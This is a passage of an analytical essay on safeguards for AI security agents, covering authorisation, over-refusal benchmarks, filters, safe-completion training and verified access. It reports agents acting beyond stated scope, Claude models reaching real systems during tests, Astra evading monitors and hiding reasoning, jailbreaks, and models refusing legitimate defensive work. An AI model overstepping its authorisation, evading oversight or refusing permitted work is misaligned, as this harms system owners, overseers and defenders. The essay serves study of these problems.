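Their framework sorts targets into three classes. Agents should always refuse to attack government, healthcare, power-grid and transport systems, and should always help with practice targets such as deliberately vulnerable training sites. For all other targets, the decision depends on context. Jones and colleagues say this last class covers most security work, and they concede that agents "cannot reliably verify legitimate authorization". The framework therefore leaves the most common cases to be worked out later. Agents following it would also refuse to help a hospital test its own systems.

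Jones and colleagues tested eight models from American companies on 20 web-security tasks, five times each. In one version, the target was a toy page presented under a real site's address, so an agent that looked closely could have learned that attacking it was harmless. In another, the target combined a real site from one of the always-refuse sectors with planted flaws. The table gives refusal rates for both versions. Its last two columns show how often each model judged a realistic target to be a real production system after fetching one page, first with the target under its own address and then under a local one.

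| Model | Refused toy targets | Refused realistic targets | Recognised as real, own address | Recognised as real, local address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0% | 74% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 62% | 82% | 15% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 100% | 21% | 98% | 7% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 99% | 5% or less | 73% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 0% | 85% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 0% | 61% | 0% |
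| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 5% or less | 25% | 0% |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 3% | 5% or less | 35% | 2% |

Sonnet 4.5 refused every task with a harmless target and none with a realistic one, the reverse of what the researchers wanted. Six of the eight models refused at most 5% of the realistic tasks. Agents inspected the target and then refused in only 18 of 800 runs. GPT-5.2 refused most often, but only 13 of its 62 refusals came after it had inspected the target.

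The comparison between toy and realistic targets doesn't isolate the effect of realism, because the wording of the requests probably mattered too. When the researchers asked agents why they had gone ahead with the realistic tasks, the agents commonly cited the authorisation, scope and rules of engagement in the prompt. In a separate set of tasks, where agents only planned tests of real websites, 69% of the explanations mentioned a defensive purpose that the prompt had never stated. Refusing a task that targets a toy page under a government address is also a fairly sensible mistake, since few people outside a laboratory set up such a page.

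Newer models have replaced most of these eight, and Saebo and colleagues' results suggest that the leading closed products now refuse far more exploit work. But their test didn't vary whether the target was real or a practice system, so it doesn't show whether newer models inspect targets better.

### What inspection can't establish

Recognising a real system was not enough to make the models stop. Opus 4.5 judged 85% of the realistic targets under their own addresses to be real and refused none of them. One explanation is that it accepted the prompt's claim of authorisation. It could not have checked that claim by looking at the website, because a hospital's login page looks the same whether or not the hospital has hired a tester.

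Inspection can also give the wrong answer. When the real sites appeared under a local address, no model recognised more than 15% of them. The pages are untrusted text, so someone could add a notice describing a live system as a training exercise, and the agent would have to assess whether the notice was true.

A model can get false information from the people testing it as well as from attackers. After the breach at Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had reached real organisations' systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) identifies the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and Irregular as Anthropic's partner in the tests. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left the test environment connected to the internet. According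 to Tarre's *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (2026), the models' instructions had said that they were in a simulation with no internet access.

Anthropic later disclosed a fourth case, from January 2026. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026) reports that an early version of Opus 4.6 gained administrator access to a third party's system and read personal information, treating this as authorised by the test. Rating the content of these jobs would not have helped, because attacking the intended target was permitted. More careful inspection might have helped if the models had given signs that the systems were real more weight than their instructions.

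An agent that inspects a target to find out whether a task is authorised is already acting on that target. Fetching a public page does no more than an ordinary visitor would. But a thorough inspection also looks for other services and machines, which comes close to reconnaissance, the first stage of an attack. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts a single scan of a network outside the agreed scope as an out-of-scope action. Under that rule, an agent that scans such a network to find out whether it is in scope has already committed a violation.

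### When the permission is written down

Even when an honest user states exactly what the owner has allowed, the agent still has to apply those limits to each action. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 security tasks in which the agent can reach its goal only by breaking a stated limit, so the right outcome is to stop and report.

One task asked the agent to check whether an ordinary helpdesk account could read a restricted support ticket, without changing who owned any ticket. The agent was supposed to try opening the ticket from that account. Assigning the ticket to the account first would let the account read it, but the instructions ruled that out. Both actions involve the same system, login and goal, so an agent can tell which one is allowed only by checking each against the written limits.

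Eight models stayed in scope in 34.4% to 86.7% of runs, depending on the model. Opus 4.8 completed more tasks than Sonnet 4.6 without limits (81.1% against 71.1%), yet it stayed within the limits about twice as often when they applied (70.0% against 34.4%). Trinity Large Thinking had the best adherence but completed only 12.2% of the tasks even without limits, so its high adherence may partly reflect a lack of skill. In 46 runs, an agent obtained the secret through a forbidden action but never submitted it. Caldwell and colleagues often saw agents recognise that they had gone too far and look for a permitted route, but only after the violation.

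These rates overstate the problem for ordinary work, where an agent usually has a permitted way to finish. The model that judged the runs also wrongly flagged some, and correcting for this raises Opus 4.8's rate to 77.4%. People also found rule-breaking hard to judge, and five experts who reviewed 100 runs reached a unanimous verdict on only 68.

Caldwell and colleagues stated each limit both as a casual message and as a formal brief with headings for what was in and out of scope. The formal version made no consistent difference, and they conclude that formal wording "is not an enforcement mechanism".

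Having a professional in charge doesn't solve the problem either. Yu and colleagues gave 40 testers, matched in pairs by experience, eight hours to test identical networks with the same authorised scope. Half could use Claude Code running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Those with AI help made more valid findings and covered more of the network, but they also did much more out-of-scope testing. What the model discovered and what the testers told it changed which targets it treated as permitted during the job. The scope set at the start of a long session may therefore have less effect on the agent's choices several hours later.

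### Checking permission outside the model

If a model can't verify permission and doesn't reliably respect it, other software could verify and enforce it. Penetration testing agents seldom have such software today. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (2026), a review of their security, finds that existing protections generally aren't designed to verify the intent behind an action or enforce detailed authorisation.

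In *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, Fernández-Fernández (2026) proposes a mathematical proof that links the agent, the exact request, the circumstances and the policy that permits the request. A service could check the proof before acting, without access to the private details behind it. But the work is a proof of concept, and a valid proof would show only that the request satisfies somebody's policy. The service would still need to confirm that whoever set the policy had the right to do so for the system under test.

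For websites, a harness could ask the user to place a verification code on the target, as organisations that issue security certificates do to confirm who controls an address. This would stop someone from naming a stranger's site and claiming to own it. It would not help with a folder of source code, which has no owner the harness can contact. It also wouldn't prove that the user has permission, because an intruder who had already taken over a website could place the verification code there too.

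## What do refusals cost defenders?

A model usually can't check who has permission, so it sometimes refuses to help people who read malware, reproduce attacks and look for weaknesses in order to protect computer systems. Often they lose only the minute it takes to reword a question, but a refusal can also delay an investigation while an intruder is still inside the system.

### Defensive Refusal Bias

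*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale et al., 2026) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B on 2,390 prompts from defenders at the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, an authorised event where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The refusal counts include evasive answers and answers too general to be useful, as well as outright refusals. The overall refusal rate was 12.2%. Claude refused most often (19.5%), followed by GPT-4o (10.2%) and Llama (6.6%).

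The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (changing a system's settings to make it harder to attack), 34.3% about malware analysis, 22.7% about vulnerability assessment and 18.9% about incident response. They refused no requests about log analysis, which students can usually discuss without mentioning attack techniques.

Campbell and colleagues also searched the prompts for 11 security-sensitive words, such as "exploit" and "payload", and for signs that the user had authority, such as a mention of the competition or the "blue team" (the defending side).

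| Prompts | Refused |
|---|---|
| No security-sensitive word | 11.2% |
| Security-sensitive word | 30.5% |
| No claim of authority | 11.6% |
| Claim of authority | 21.8% |
| Security-sensitive word, no claim of authority | 28.7% |
| Security-sensitive word and claim of authority | 50.0% |

Models refused prompts with a security-sensitive word 2.72 times as often as prompts without one. They also refused more often when a prompt included a claim of authority, even though all such claims in the study were true. When the researchers reworded prompts to remove the claim, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. In one case, Llama refused to help write a password-testing tool for a cybersecurity competition try-out, then gave a full answer when the prompt called it a "challenge" and didn't mention training competitors.

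*AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) also reports that models seemed slightly more willing to help when a defender described damage already under way. This effect disappeared if the prompt also contained a security-sensitive word or a claim of authority. The paper gives no figures for this.

### What the models may have learned

A list of forbidden words can't explain most of these refusals. The reported rates imply that only about one prompt in 20 contained any of the 11 words, and that nearly nine in ten refused prompts contained none of them.

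Campbell and colleagues therefore tried to predict refusals from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They scored each predictor by how often it ranked a refused prompt above an accepted one, so guessing would score 0.5. Embeddings scored 0.827, while the word and authority markers together scored 0.572. Refused prompts also clustered by meaning, with refusals making up 32.7% of the ten prompts closest to a refused one and 12.3% of the ten closest to an accepted one.

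The models thus seem to have learned to refuse requests that resemble harmful ones in meaning. Refusal training would be expected to teach this, since its examples rarely include proof of who is asking. For example, a question about how a piece of malware survives a restart is close in meaning to a request for malware that can survive one, whoever sends it.

Campbell and colleagues suggest two explanations for the effect of claiming authority. Models may treat a justification as a sign that the request is sensitive, or they may have learned that people trying to get around safety training often invent one. That lesson would be reasonable if attackers claim authority more often than honest users do, but it penalises a student who tells the truth. Newer models don't all behave this way. In Saebo and colleagues' tests, stated purposes hardly changed the decisions of three of the five models.

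### How far to trust the percentages

The other rates imply that the 50.0% figure comes from only about ten prompts that had both a security-sensitive word and a claim of authority. The paper doesn't give the number of prompts for each kind of task, so 43.8% could be as few as seven refusals out of 16. Some of the results also overlap. For example, the word "exploit" counts as security-sensitive and also puts a prompt in the vulnerability category.

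Campbell and colleagues detected refusals by searching responses for typical phrases. On a sample of 200 responses, the labels from this method matched those of human reviewers 80% of the time. The method labelled 50% of the sample as refusals, while the reviewers labelled 35%. One of the phrases is a warning that something could be misused, so a response that fully answers a question about an exploit but includes such a warning would count as a refusal. This could exaggerate the effect of security-sensitive words, because answers about exploits are more likely to carry warnings.

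The rewording test has a weakness too. The paper describes rewording prompts that the models had refused. If the researchers didn't also retest the prompts the models had accepted, the refusal rate could only fall, and some of the drop may be ordinary variation between runs.

All three models date from 2024, and each prompt was a single message with no tools. Campbell and colleagues argue that refusals would hurt agents more, because a person can reword a question while an agent may stop without anyone noticing. They didn't test this, but simple arithmetic supports it. If each of five steps in an investigation had an independent 12.2% chance of refusal, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.878⁵, or about 48%.

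### The blocked investigation at Hugging Face

In July 2026, Hugging Face's responders asked hosted frontier models to analyse logs from the break-in by OpenAI's agents. The logs contained large amounts of real attack code and commands. Hugging Face says the providers' guardrails blocked these requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. The analysis took hours, and the team's company says such work usually takes days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data, including stolen credentials, inside the team's company.

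The first disclosure didn't name the hosted models, but *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. According to Hugging Face's later report, they "refused a large part of that work". Neither account establishes whether the models themselves declined or a separate filter stopped the requests. The remedy depends on which it was, because a provider can relax a filter for one customer but usually has to retrain a model to change what it refuses. OpenAI has since accepted Hugging Face into its trusted access programme for cyber defence, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

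Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that responders can't have tools "refusing to examine malicious payloads" during an active incident. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) notes that his business is built around open-source AI, so he has an interest in this conclusion. The company's disclosure is more moderate. It advises defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own infrastructure, but says the experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

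Rob Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the breach, similarly advises responders to test an open-weight model before they need it. In a post for the security training organisation SANS, he argues that a process for requesting exceptions doesn't help in the middle of an attack. A company without suitable hardware or staff would find this harder than Hugging Face did. The case shows that safeguards can obstruct an emergency investigation, but not how much damage that does, because the disclosure includes no estimate of the time lost to the blocked requests.

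### Refusals by the model and blocks by a filter

Blocks also happen in ordinary development. KIberblick's *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026) describes a developer who asked Claude Code to look for simple security flaws in his own project. Claude Code found one that needed a one-line fix before Anthropic's cyber safeguards stopped the work. He finished the analysis with GLM 5.3. Under Anthropic's usage policy, users may do security research on systems they own, and a block doesn't by itself mean they broke the rules. The developer's story is a single account, and he didn't say which Claude model he was using. But *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes a DeepLearning.AI team that had similar trouble with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol when it tried to review its own software.

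A filter can also weaken an answer without refusing the request. The Context (2026) reports that when Fable's safeguards flagged a request, the less capable Opus 4.8 answered it. Matt Suiche, a security specialist, said that even asking for "secure code" could trigger the switch, and suspected that the filter reacted to keywords. A study that counted only refusals would miss these weaker answers.

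Researchers studying the effects of refusal training have to record the model's own refusals separately from those produced by filters. Campbell and colleagues searched the text of responses for refusal phrases, so they probably measured mostly the models' own refusals, but in Saebo and colleagues' tests, filters produced nearly all of the refusals.

### How earlier messages change the answer

*Same Request, Different Boundary* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) recorded filter blocks separately and tested whether a conversation's history affects the response. Its benchmark, 3R-Bench, has 150 real questions from a security forum. Three experts classed 50 as benign, 50 as ambiguous and 50 as high-risk. The labels required judgement. For example, one high-risk question came from someone who said they were testing their own website, but a full answer would have helped anyone get around the site's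 limit on login attempts.

In one experiment, the researchers preceded each ambiguous question with forged exchanges that made it appear the model had already refused or answered the same question twice. Across eight models, the share of full answers was 75.3% with no history, 57.8% after forged refusals and 81.0% after forged answers. A smaller repeat of the experiment reproduced the drop but not the rise. Benign questions were almost unaffected, with 397 of 400 still receiving full answers after a forged refusal.

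A defender who repeats a refused question in the same conversation may therefore do worse than one who starts a new one. The experiment doesn't show whether refusal of an unrelated question has the same effect, because every forged refusal concerned the question being tested.

In another experiment, a longer dialogue led up to the request in stages, from an explanation to a limited demonstration, and ended with a request for another version. The share of full answers fell from 74.2% to 57.2%, although splitting a request into steps is supposed to help attackers. The drop was largest for ambiguous requests (72.0% to 49.5%), followed by high-risk ones (51.0% to 32.0%), but the share also fell for benign requests (99.5% to 90.0%), where more caution wasn't warranted.

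The average hides opposite changes in different models. The table shows five of the eight, with 75 requests each.

| Model | Full answers, asked directly | Full answers, after dialogue | Filter blocks, asked directly | Filter blocks, after dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72 | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 46 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39 | 46 | 10 | 0 |
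| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44 | 59 | 19 | 0 |

After the dialogue, OpenAI's filter blocked Sol 19 fewer times and Terra 10 fewer times, but their full answers increased by only 15 and 7. Both models themselves declined slightly more often on the same tasks. A single refusal rate would have hidden these opposite changes.

Yang and colleagues tested chat responses without tools, and the models hadn't written the histories themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the tested models, also classified the responses. Three experts reviewed 200 of its classifications from the direct and forged-history tests and confirmed them all after discussion.

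### Routine biology and concealed hazards

Biologists have the same difficulty, since research on a treatment may need the same methods as research on a weapon. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks with a concealed hazard. One routine task resembled developing an antivenom and named the toxin. One hazardous task was to produce an unnamed protein that only the attached data showed to be toxic.

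The researchers tested 16 configurations, each a model paired with a harness, and ran every task three times. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on concealed hazards. Nearly every configuration refused routine tasks more often than concealed hazards. Configurations that refused more routine tasks also tended to refuse more concealed hazards, with a correlation of 0.91.

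Provider filters caused most of the refusals. For GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks, and the model itself declined another 4%. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the filters responded to the wording of the request, but the danger was in data that a filter reading only the request wouldn't check.

The researchers also asked agents to judge whether a task was safe instead of carrying it out. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly rejected between 14.5% and 19.6% of the concealed hazards, up from 13% when asked to do the tasks. The gain is small, and filters blocked so many requests that few were left for the agents to judge.

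The benchmark's design partly explains its main result. The experts who wrote it hid the hazards from superficial checks, and many of the routine tasks contain alarming words. The result shows how filters can fail, but not how often they fail in a normal laboratory's work. The routine tasks are also not perfectly safe, and Wintermute and colleagues say there is no agreed refusal rate for developers to aim for. Several of these researchers work for companies with an interest in fewer refusals. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes one of them, Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, describing his daily experience with frontier AI as "one of frustration".

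Models can sometimes recognise a concealed purpose. *ABC-Bench* (2026) includes a task worded to hide a harmful aim, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused it every time. Perhaps the aim was easier to infer because it was in the request and not in an attached file.

Developers don't always have to give up safety to reduce over-refusal. *BioTIER* (2026) cites a comparison of 32 models in which those that blocked more toxic prompts also tended to reject more benign ones. But it also cites work in which training models to reason in a structured way reduced over-refusal without making them less safe.

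### How many blocked requests are malicious?

Like a detector that looks for harmful sessions, a filter on single requests will mostly stop honest people if attackers are rare. Suppose one request in 1,000 is malicious, and a filter catches 90% of those but wrongly blocks 5% of the rest. Out of a million requests, 1,000 are malicious and the filter stops 900. It also stops 5% of the other 999,000, which is 49,950. The malicious share of blocked requests is

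900 ÷ (900 + 49,950) ≈ 1.8%

The table changes one assumption at a time. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

| Assumption changed | Malicious requests blocked | Honest requests blocked | Malicious share of blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% |
| Filter catches every malicious request | 1,000 | 49,950 | 2.0% |
| Filter wrongly blocks 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| Filter wrongly blocks 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
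| One request in 100 is malicious | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |

Reducing false blocks greatly lowers the share of blocked users who are legitimate, far more than catching the last 100 attackers would. That share also depends on the base rate of attackers. Attackers are probably more common among people who ask for exploits than among people who ask for help with code, so a filter that examines only requests for exploits would block fewer legitimate users for each attacker it catches.

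The filter still has some use, even though only 1.8% of the requests it blocks are malicious. A blocked request is about 18 times as likely to be malicious as an average one, and only about one in 9,500 of the requests that get through is malicious.

### Can one prevented attack justify the blocks?

People usually defend strict filters by arguing that one prevented attack may outweigh many blocked honest requests. The filter in the example blocks about 55 honest requests for each malicious one, so it is worthwhile if stopping a malicious request prevents more than 55 times the harm of an average false block.

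Suppose a false block costs $20 of someone's time, or about $1 million in total, and one malicious request in 1,000 would otherwise lead to an attack costing $5 million. Each correct block then prevents $5,000 of harm on average. The 900 correct blocks prevent $4.5 million of harm, which is more than the false blocks cost, so the filter is worth having.

But if 90% of the blocked attackers get the same help from another model, the benefit falls to $450,000 and the filter costs more than it saves. False blocks can also cause rare disasters for defenders. If one of the 49,950 delays an incident responder long enough for an intruder to do another $5 million of damage, that alone cancels the original benefit.

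The benefit of refusals therefore depends heavily on what attackers can get elsewhere. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, cited the Hugging Face case to argue that American companies gain nothing by restricting tasks that Chinese models perform. According to Forlini, GLM 5.2 was reportedly about as good as Opus 4.8. If so, attackers refused by Opus 4.8 may lose little by switching to GLM 5.2, though a filter on a stronger model such as Fable could still keep valuable capabilities from them.

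Attackers do try to use hosted models. Anthropic's *Security* page summarises eight months of disrupting operations that tried to use Claude maliciously. Developers also have political reasons to be strict. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to block distribution of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports that someone had got around Fable's cyber safeguards.

Providers could supply some of the missing evidence by having independent reviewers examine random samples of blocked and allowed requests. The reviewers would count model refusals separately from filter blocks. The results would show how many honest users the safeguards stop and how many attackers they miss. Reviewers would sometimes need to contact the user or the owner of a system, because the text alone may not show whether a request was honest.

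Researchers could measure how much the filters slow defenders by randomly assigning experienced responders to contain the same simulated break-in with or without the filters, and comparing how long they take. A similar trial in an isolated network could measure how much the filters slow an attacker who can switch to an open-weight model. It is much harder to learn what real attackers do after a block, because they may move to a model the provider can't monitor.

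## What do developers add to refusal training?

Developers have added better options than a flat refusal, and more checks outside the model. OpenAI trains its models to give as much of an answer as is safe, and Anthropic can pass a risky request to a weaker model. Both companies also screen requests with classifiers and loosen their restrictions for users whose identity or organisation they have checked. These measures make a wrong decision less harmful, but they can't show whether a system's owner has agreed to a particular job.

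### Safe completions

OpenAI introduced safe-completion training with GPT-5 in August 2025. It grades the content of the model's response rather than whether the model refuses. Yuan and colleagues began by training the model on examples of three kinds of response: full answers to harmless requests, general guidance without usable detail on restricted subjects, and, for all other requests, refusals that suggest something the model can help with.

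OpenAI also changed its policy on illicit behaviour. Under the old rules, the model refused any request that sought or closely resembled instructions for wrongdoing. Now a response breaks the policy if it would make a harmful act materially easier. The model can therefore give a broad overview of well-known methods if asked how car thieves work. It should still refuse anyone who states a harmful aim, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

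During reinforcement learning, the reward is the helpfulness score multiplied by the safety score, both between 0 and 1. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a clear reason for declining or a safer alternative. In this example, with invented scores, a user asks how someone could exploit a flaw in a login page.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working exploit | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
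| Explanation of the flaw and its repair | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Refusal with a useful suggestion | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

Even with the scores multiplied, an explanation that partly violates the policy can earn more than one that fully complies. A more detailed explanation that scored 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety would earn 0.63, slightly more than the fully compliant one. The method therefore depends on the grader giving a low safety score to any explanation that includes details that matter for safety.

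Yuan and colleagues tested the effect of safe-completion training by comparing two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. Each model answered each of about 9,000 ChatGPT prompts on sensitive subjects four times, and another model graded the answers. In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer. Answers to malicious prompts stayed about as safe, apart from a small decline on those about illicit behaviour. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

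In the controlled comparison, helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. The researchers scored helpfulness only for safe answers, so the rise did not come from harmful ones. Part of it came from the scale, which gives a bare refusal 1 and general safety advice 2, so a model gains a point just by replacing "I can't help with that" with a warning.

The remaining failures were also less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. Outside reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy also judged answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful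 in 53% of pairs and the other model's in 30%. These results are good evidence that safe-completion training improves written answers.

### When the output is an action

A model can leave the dangerous details out of an answer, but many actions, such as deleting a branch, can't be done partially. Other actions do have a limited version. An agent asked to exploit a flaw in the login project could repair the flaw and explain why it mattered, or run the exploit only against a disposable copy. An agent asked to clean up old branches could first list the ones it would delete.

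These substitutes have problems that a partial answer doesn't. A test that shows a fix works usually has to trigger the flaw in the old version, so an attacker may also be able to use it as a proof of concept. An agent that stops halfway through changing a database may leave it worse than if it had finished or never started.

OpenAI's original method graded only the prompt and the final response, but its tests now also grade the model's actions. The "agentic safe completions" section of the GPT-6 Astra system card describes difficult examples based on real use, in which a response counts as safe only if the model's actions were allowed too. Astra was better than earlier models at recognising harm in these tasks and avoiding harmful actions. However, even a grader that sees every command may not know who owns the system the commands run on.

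### One request through Astra's layers

Suppose a developer asks Codex, running Astra, to find the security flaws in the login code and write an exploit for the worst one. The developer says the code is theirs. OpenAI's descriptions of its safeguards suggest roughly what would happen.

The trained model might find and fix the flaw and explain how serious it was, but not write a working exploit. OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones.

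Safeguard classifiers also screen the model's work and can block it. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added activation classifiers, which examine the numbers a model computes internally while it works. These may catch an exploit that the user has described as something else. They probably can't tell whether the targeted code is the user's own or stolen, because writing the exploit should produce much the same internal activity in both cases.

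According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained Astra to decline a wider range of dual-use work when OpenAI has judged the account to be higher risk. OpenAI also gives its monitoring systems more context on high-risk users, which should make decomposition harder. But an attacker may have no suspicious history if the account is new or stolen, and a professional tester's history may include many attacks.

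As the agent works, another monitor checks its reasoning and actions for anything unauthorised, mainly to catch an agent that exceeds its scope. If the monitor pauses the job, Codex may ask the developer to review the action, while a job run through OpenAI's API stops. This check has become harder to rely on. OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and reveals less incriminating information in it. Astra also sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors when testers instructed it to.

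OpenAI also looks for abuse after the fact and has a team on call around the clock to investigate newly discovered jailbreaks. Later review can lead OpenAI to close a user's account and fix the weakness that let the request through, but it can't take back an exploit the user has already copied.

Reviewing conversations later requires records, which some business customers don't allow a provider to keep. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system Anthropic is testing that helps these customers spot misuse spread across many requests while their conversations stay in their own cloud storage. The system should help a company catch a rogue employee or someone using a stolen login, but it is probably less useful when the customer itself is the attacker.

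### What the 91.5% leaves out

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate therefore fell by a factor of nearly five, from 41% to 8.5%.

The comparison probably overstates Astra's improvement over earlier models, because OpenAI used attacker models to write the system card's fixed jailbreak tests specifically to defeat those earlier models. OpenAI says their lower scores are to be expected. An attacker who studied Astra might find prompts that work better against it. To check that Astra had not just learned one attacker's style, OpenAI took half the prompts in each test from an attacker model it had not used in training.

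The system card's jailbreak tests cover the model without the production classifiers, so the 91.5% probably understates how often the whole system would stop these requests. The figure also doesn't measure how many honest requests Astra refuses, so a model that refused everything would score 100%.

A set of jailbreaks also doesn't measure the ambiguous cases, where the developer who wants an exploit for the login code and a thief send the same plain request and neither is trying to trick the model. Nor do the tests measure how much a successful request would help a real attacker. OpenAI separately tested Astra against adaptive attackers that could change their approach over several exchanges, and counted it as successful only if it resisted every attempt. Astra again did better than earlier models, and this test was more demanding because OpenAI had not trained it against those attackers.

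### Fable's fallback and access to Mythos

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards. The classifiers on Fable, the public version, block high-risk security work, such as penetration testing and writing exploits, along with most biology research.

When Fable blocks a request, a less capable model answers instead. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Opus 4.8 currently takes over cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 biology requests. The original Fable 5 told users when this happened, according to *Behold Mythos!* Honest users need that message to judge the answer, but an attacker can also learn from it that the wording triggered the filter.

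A safe completion gives a less detailed answer, while a fallback sends the request to a less capable model. A wrongly blocked developer can still get help with an ordinary bug. An attacker gets no more help than the older model would give, and Opus 4.8 has its own refusal training. A fallback works less well when a defender has a hard problem that needs the newest model. In Anthropic's test of 1,829 published flaws, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, and Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off found 81.3%. The gap between Fable and its fallback may be larger, because Opus 4.8 is older than Opus 5.5.

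Anthropic has been trying to block fewer requests. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer than Fable 5.1, with a drop of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. If those two subjects account for all the blocks, about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity, since 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%. Most of the requests that Fable no longer blocks probably come from honest users, because attackers are rare.

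Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. The drop in blocks can't establish that, because a filter that missed more attacks would also block less. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports an earlier result, that a new classifier blocked the jailbreak behind the US export controls in more than 99% of cases. This result is also limited, because it covers one known technique and attackers may use others.

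### Who gets verified access?

Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos through Anthropic's Cyber and Life Sciences Verification Programs. Claude Enterprise customers can use Mythos 5.2 without joining the cyber programme, but only through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks whether they get fixed. This route suits companies protecting their own software, and it limits the model to a narrower job than an open-ended security agent's.

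OpenAI updated its Trusted Access for Cyber programme for Astra, and offers wider access to advanced capabilities through a programme called Daybreak. At Astra's launch, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced security work. OpenAI planned to extend this access to more defenders through Daybreak Blue, but didn't say in its announcement how it would choose them.

OpenAI obtained the benchmark results in that announcement with Daybreak Blue access, not the default settings, so they indicate what Daybreak Blue unlocks. In a test on 20 recently disclosed flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol at writing exploits that could run an attacker's code. It also discovered two unknown flaws during the test. Defenders can use such exploits to prove that a flaw is serious before spending money on a repair.

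Identity checks are useful even though they can't show that a task is authorised. A person who has handed over a passport has more to lose by launching an attack and can't easily open a new account after a ban. The checks also sort users by risk. As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 of a million users are attackers, and half of the honest users get verified but only 5% of the attackers do. About one verified user in 10,000 is then an attacker, compared with one in 527 unverified users. With a gap like that, a company might reasonably relax its rules for the verified group.

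The strict rules also restrict the 499,500 honest people in the unverified group, who couldn't or didn't want to verify.

Checking a user's passport doesn't show that the target's owner agreed to the work. The extortionist who claimed to have collected bug bounties from two victims might have passed an identity check. A thief could also take over a verified account. Through prompt injection, an attacker could plant text that misleads a verified user's agent, and so gain the use of a model with fewer restrictions.

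Kale (2026) tells customers in *The waitlist is not the control* that a vendor's approval doesn't mean an organisation is ready to use such a model. A verified company still has to limit the agent's credentials and network access.

### What the safeguards hold back

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, shows how much a model like Astra can do without its safeguards. Both Astra models took control of a simulated company network in every completed run, without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The network had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

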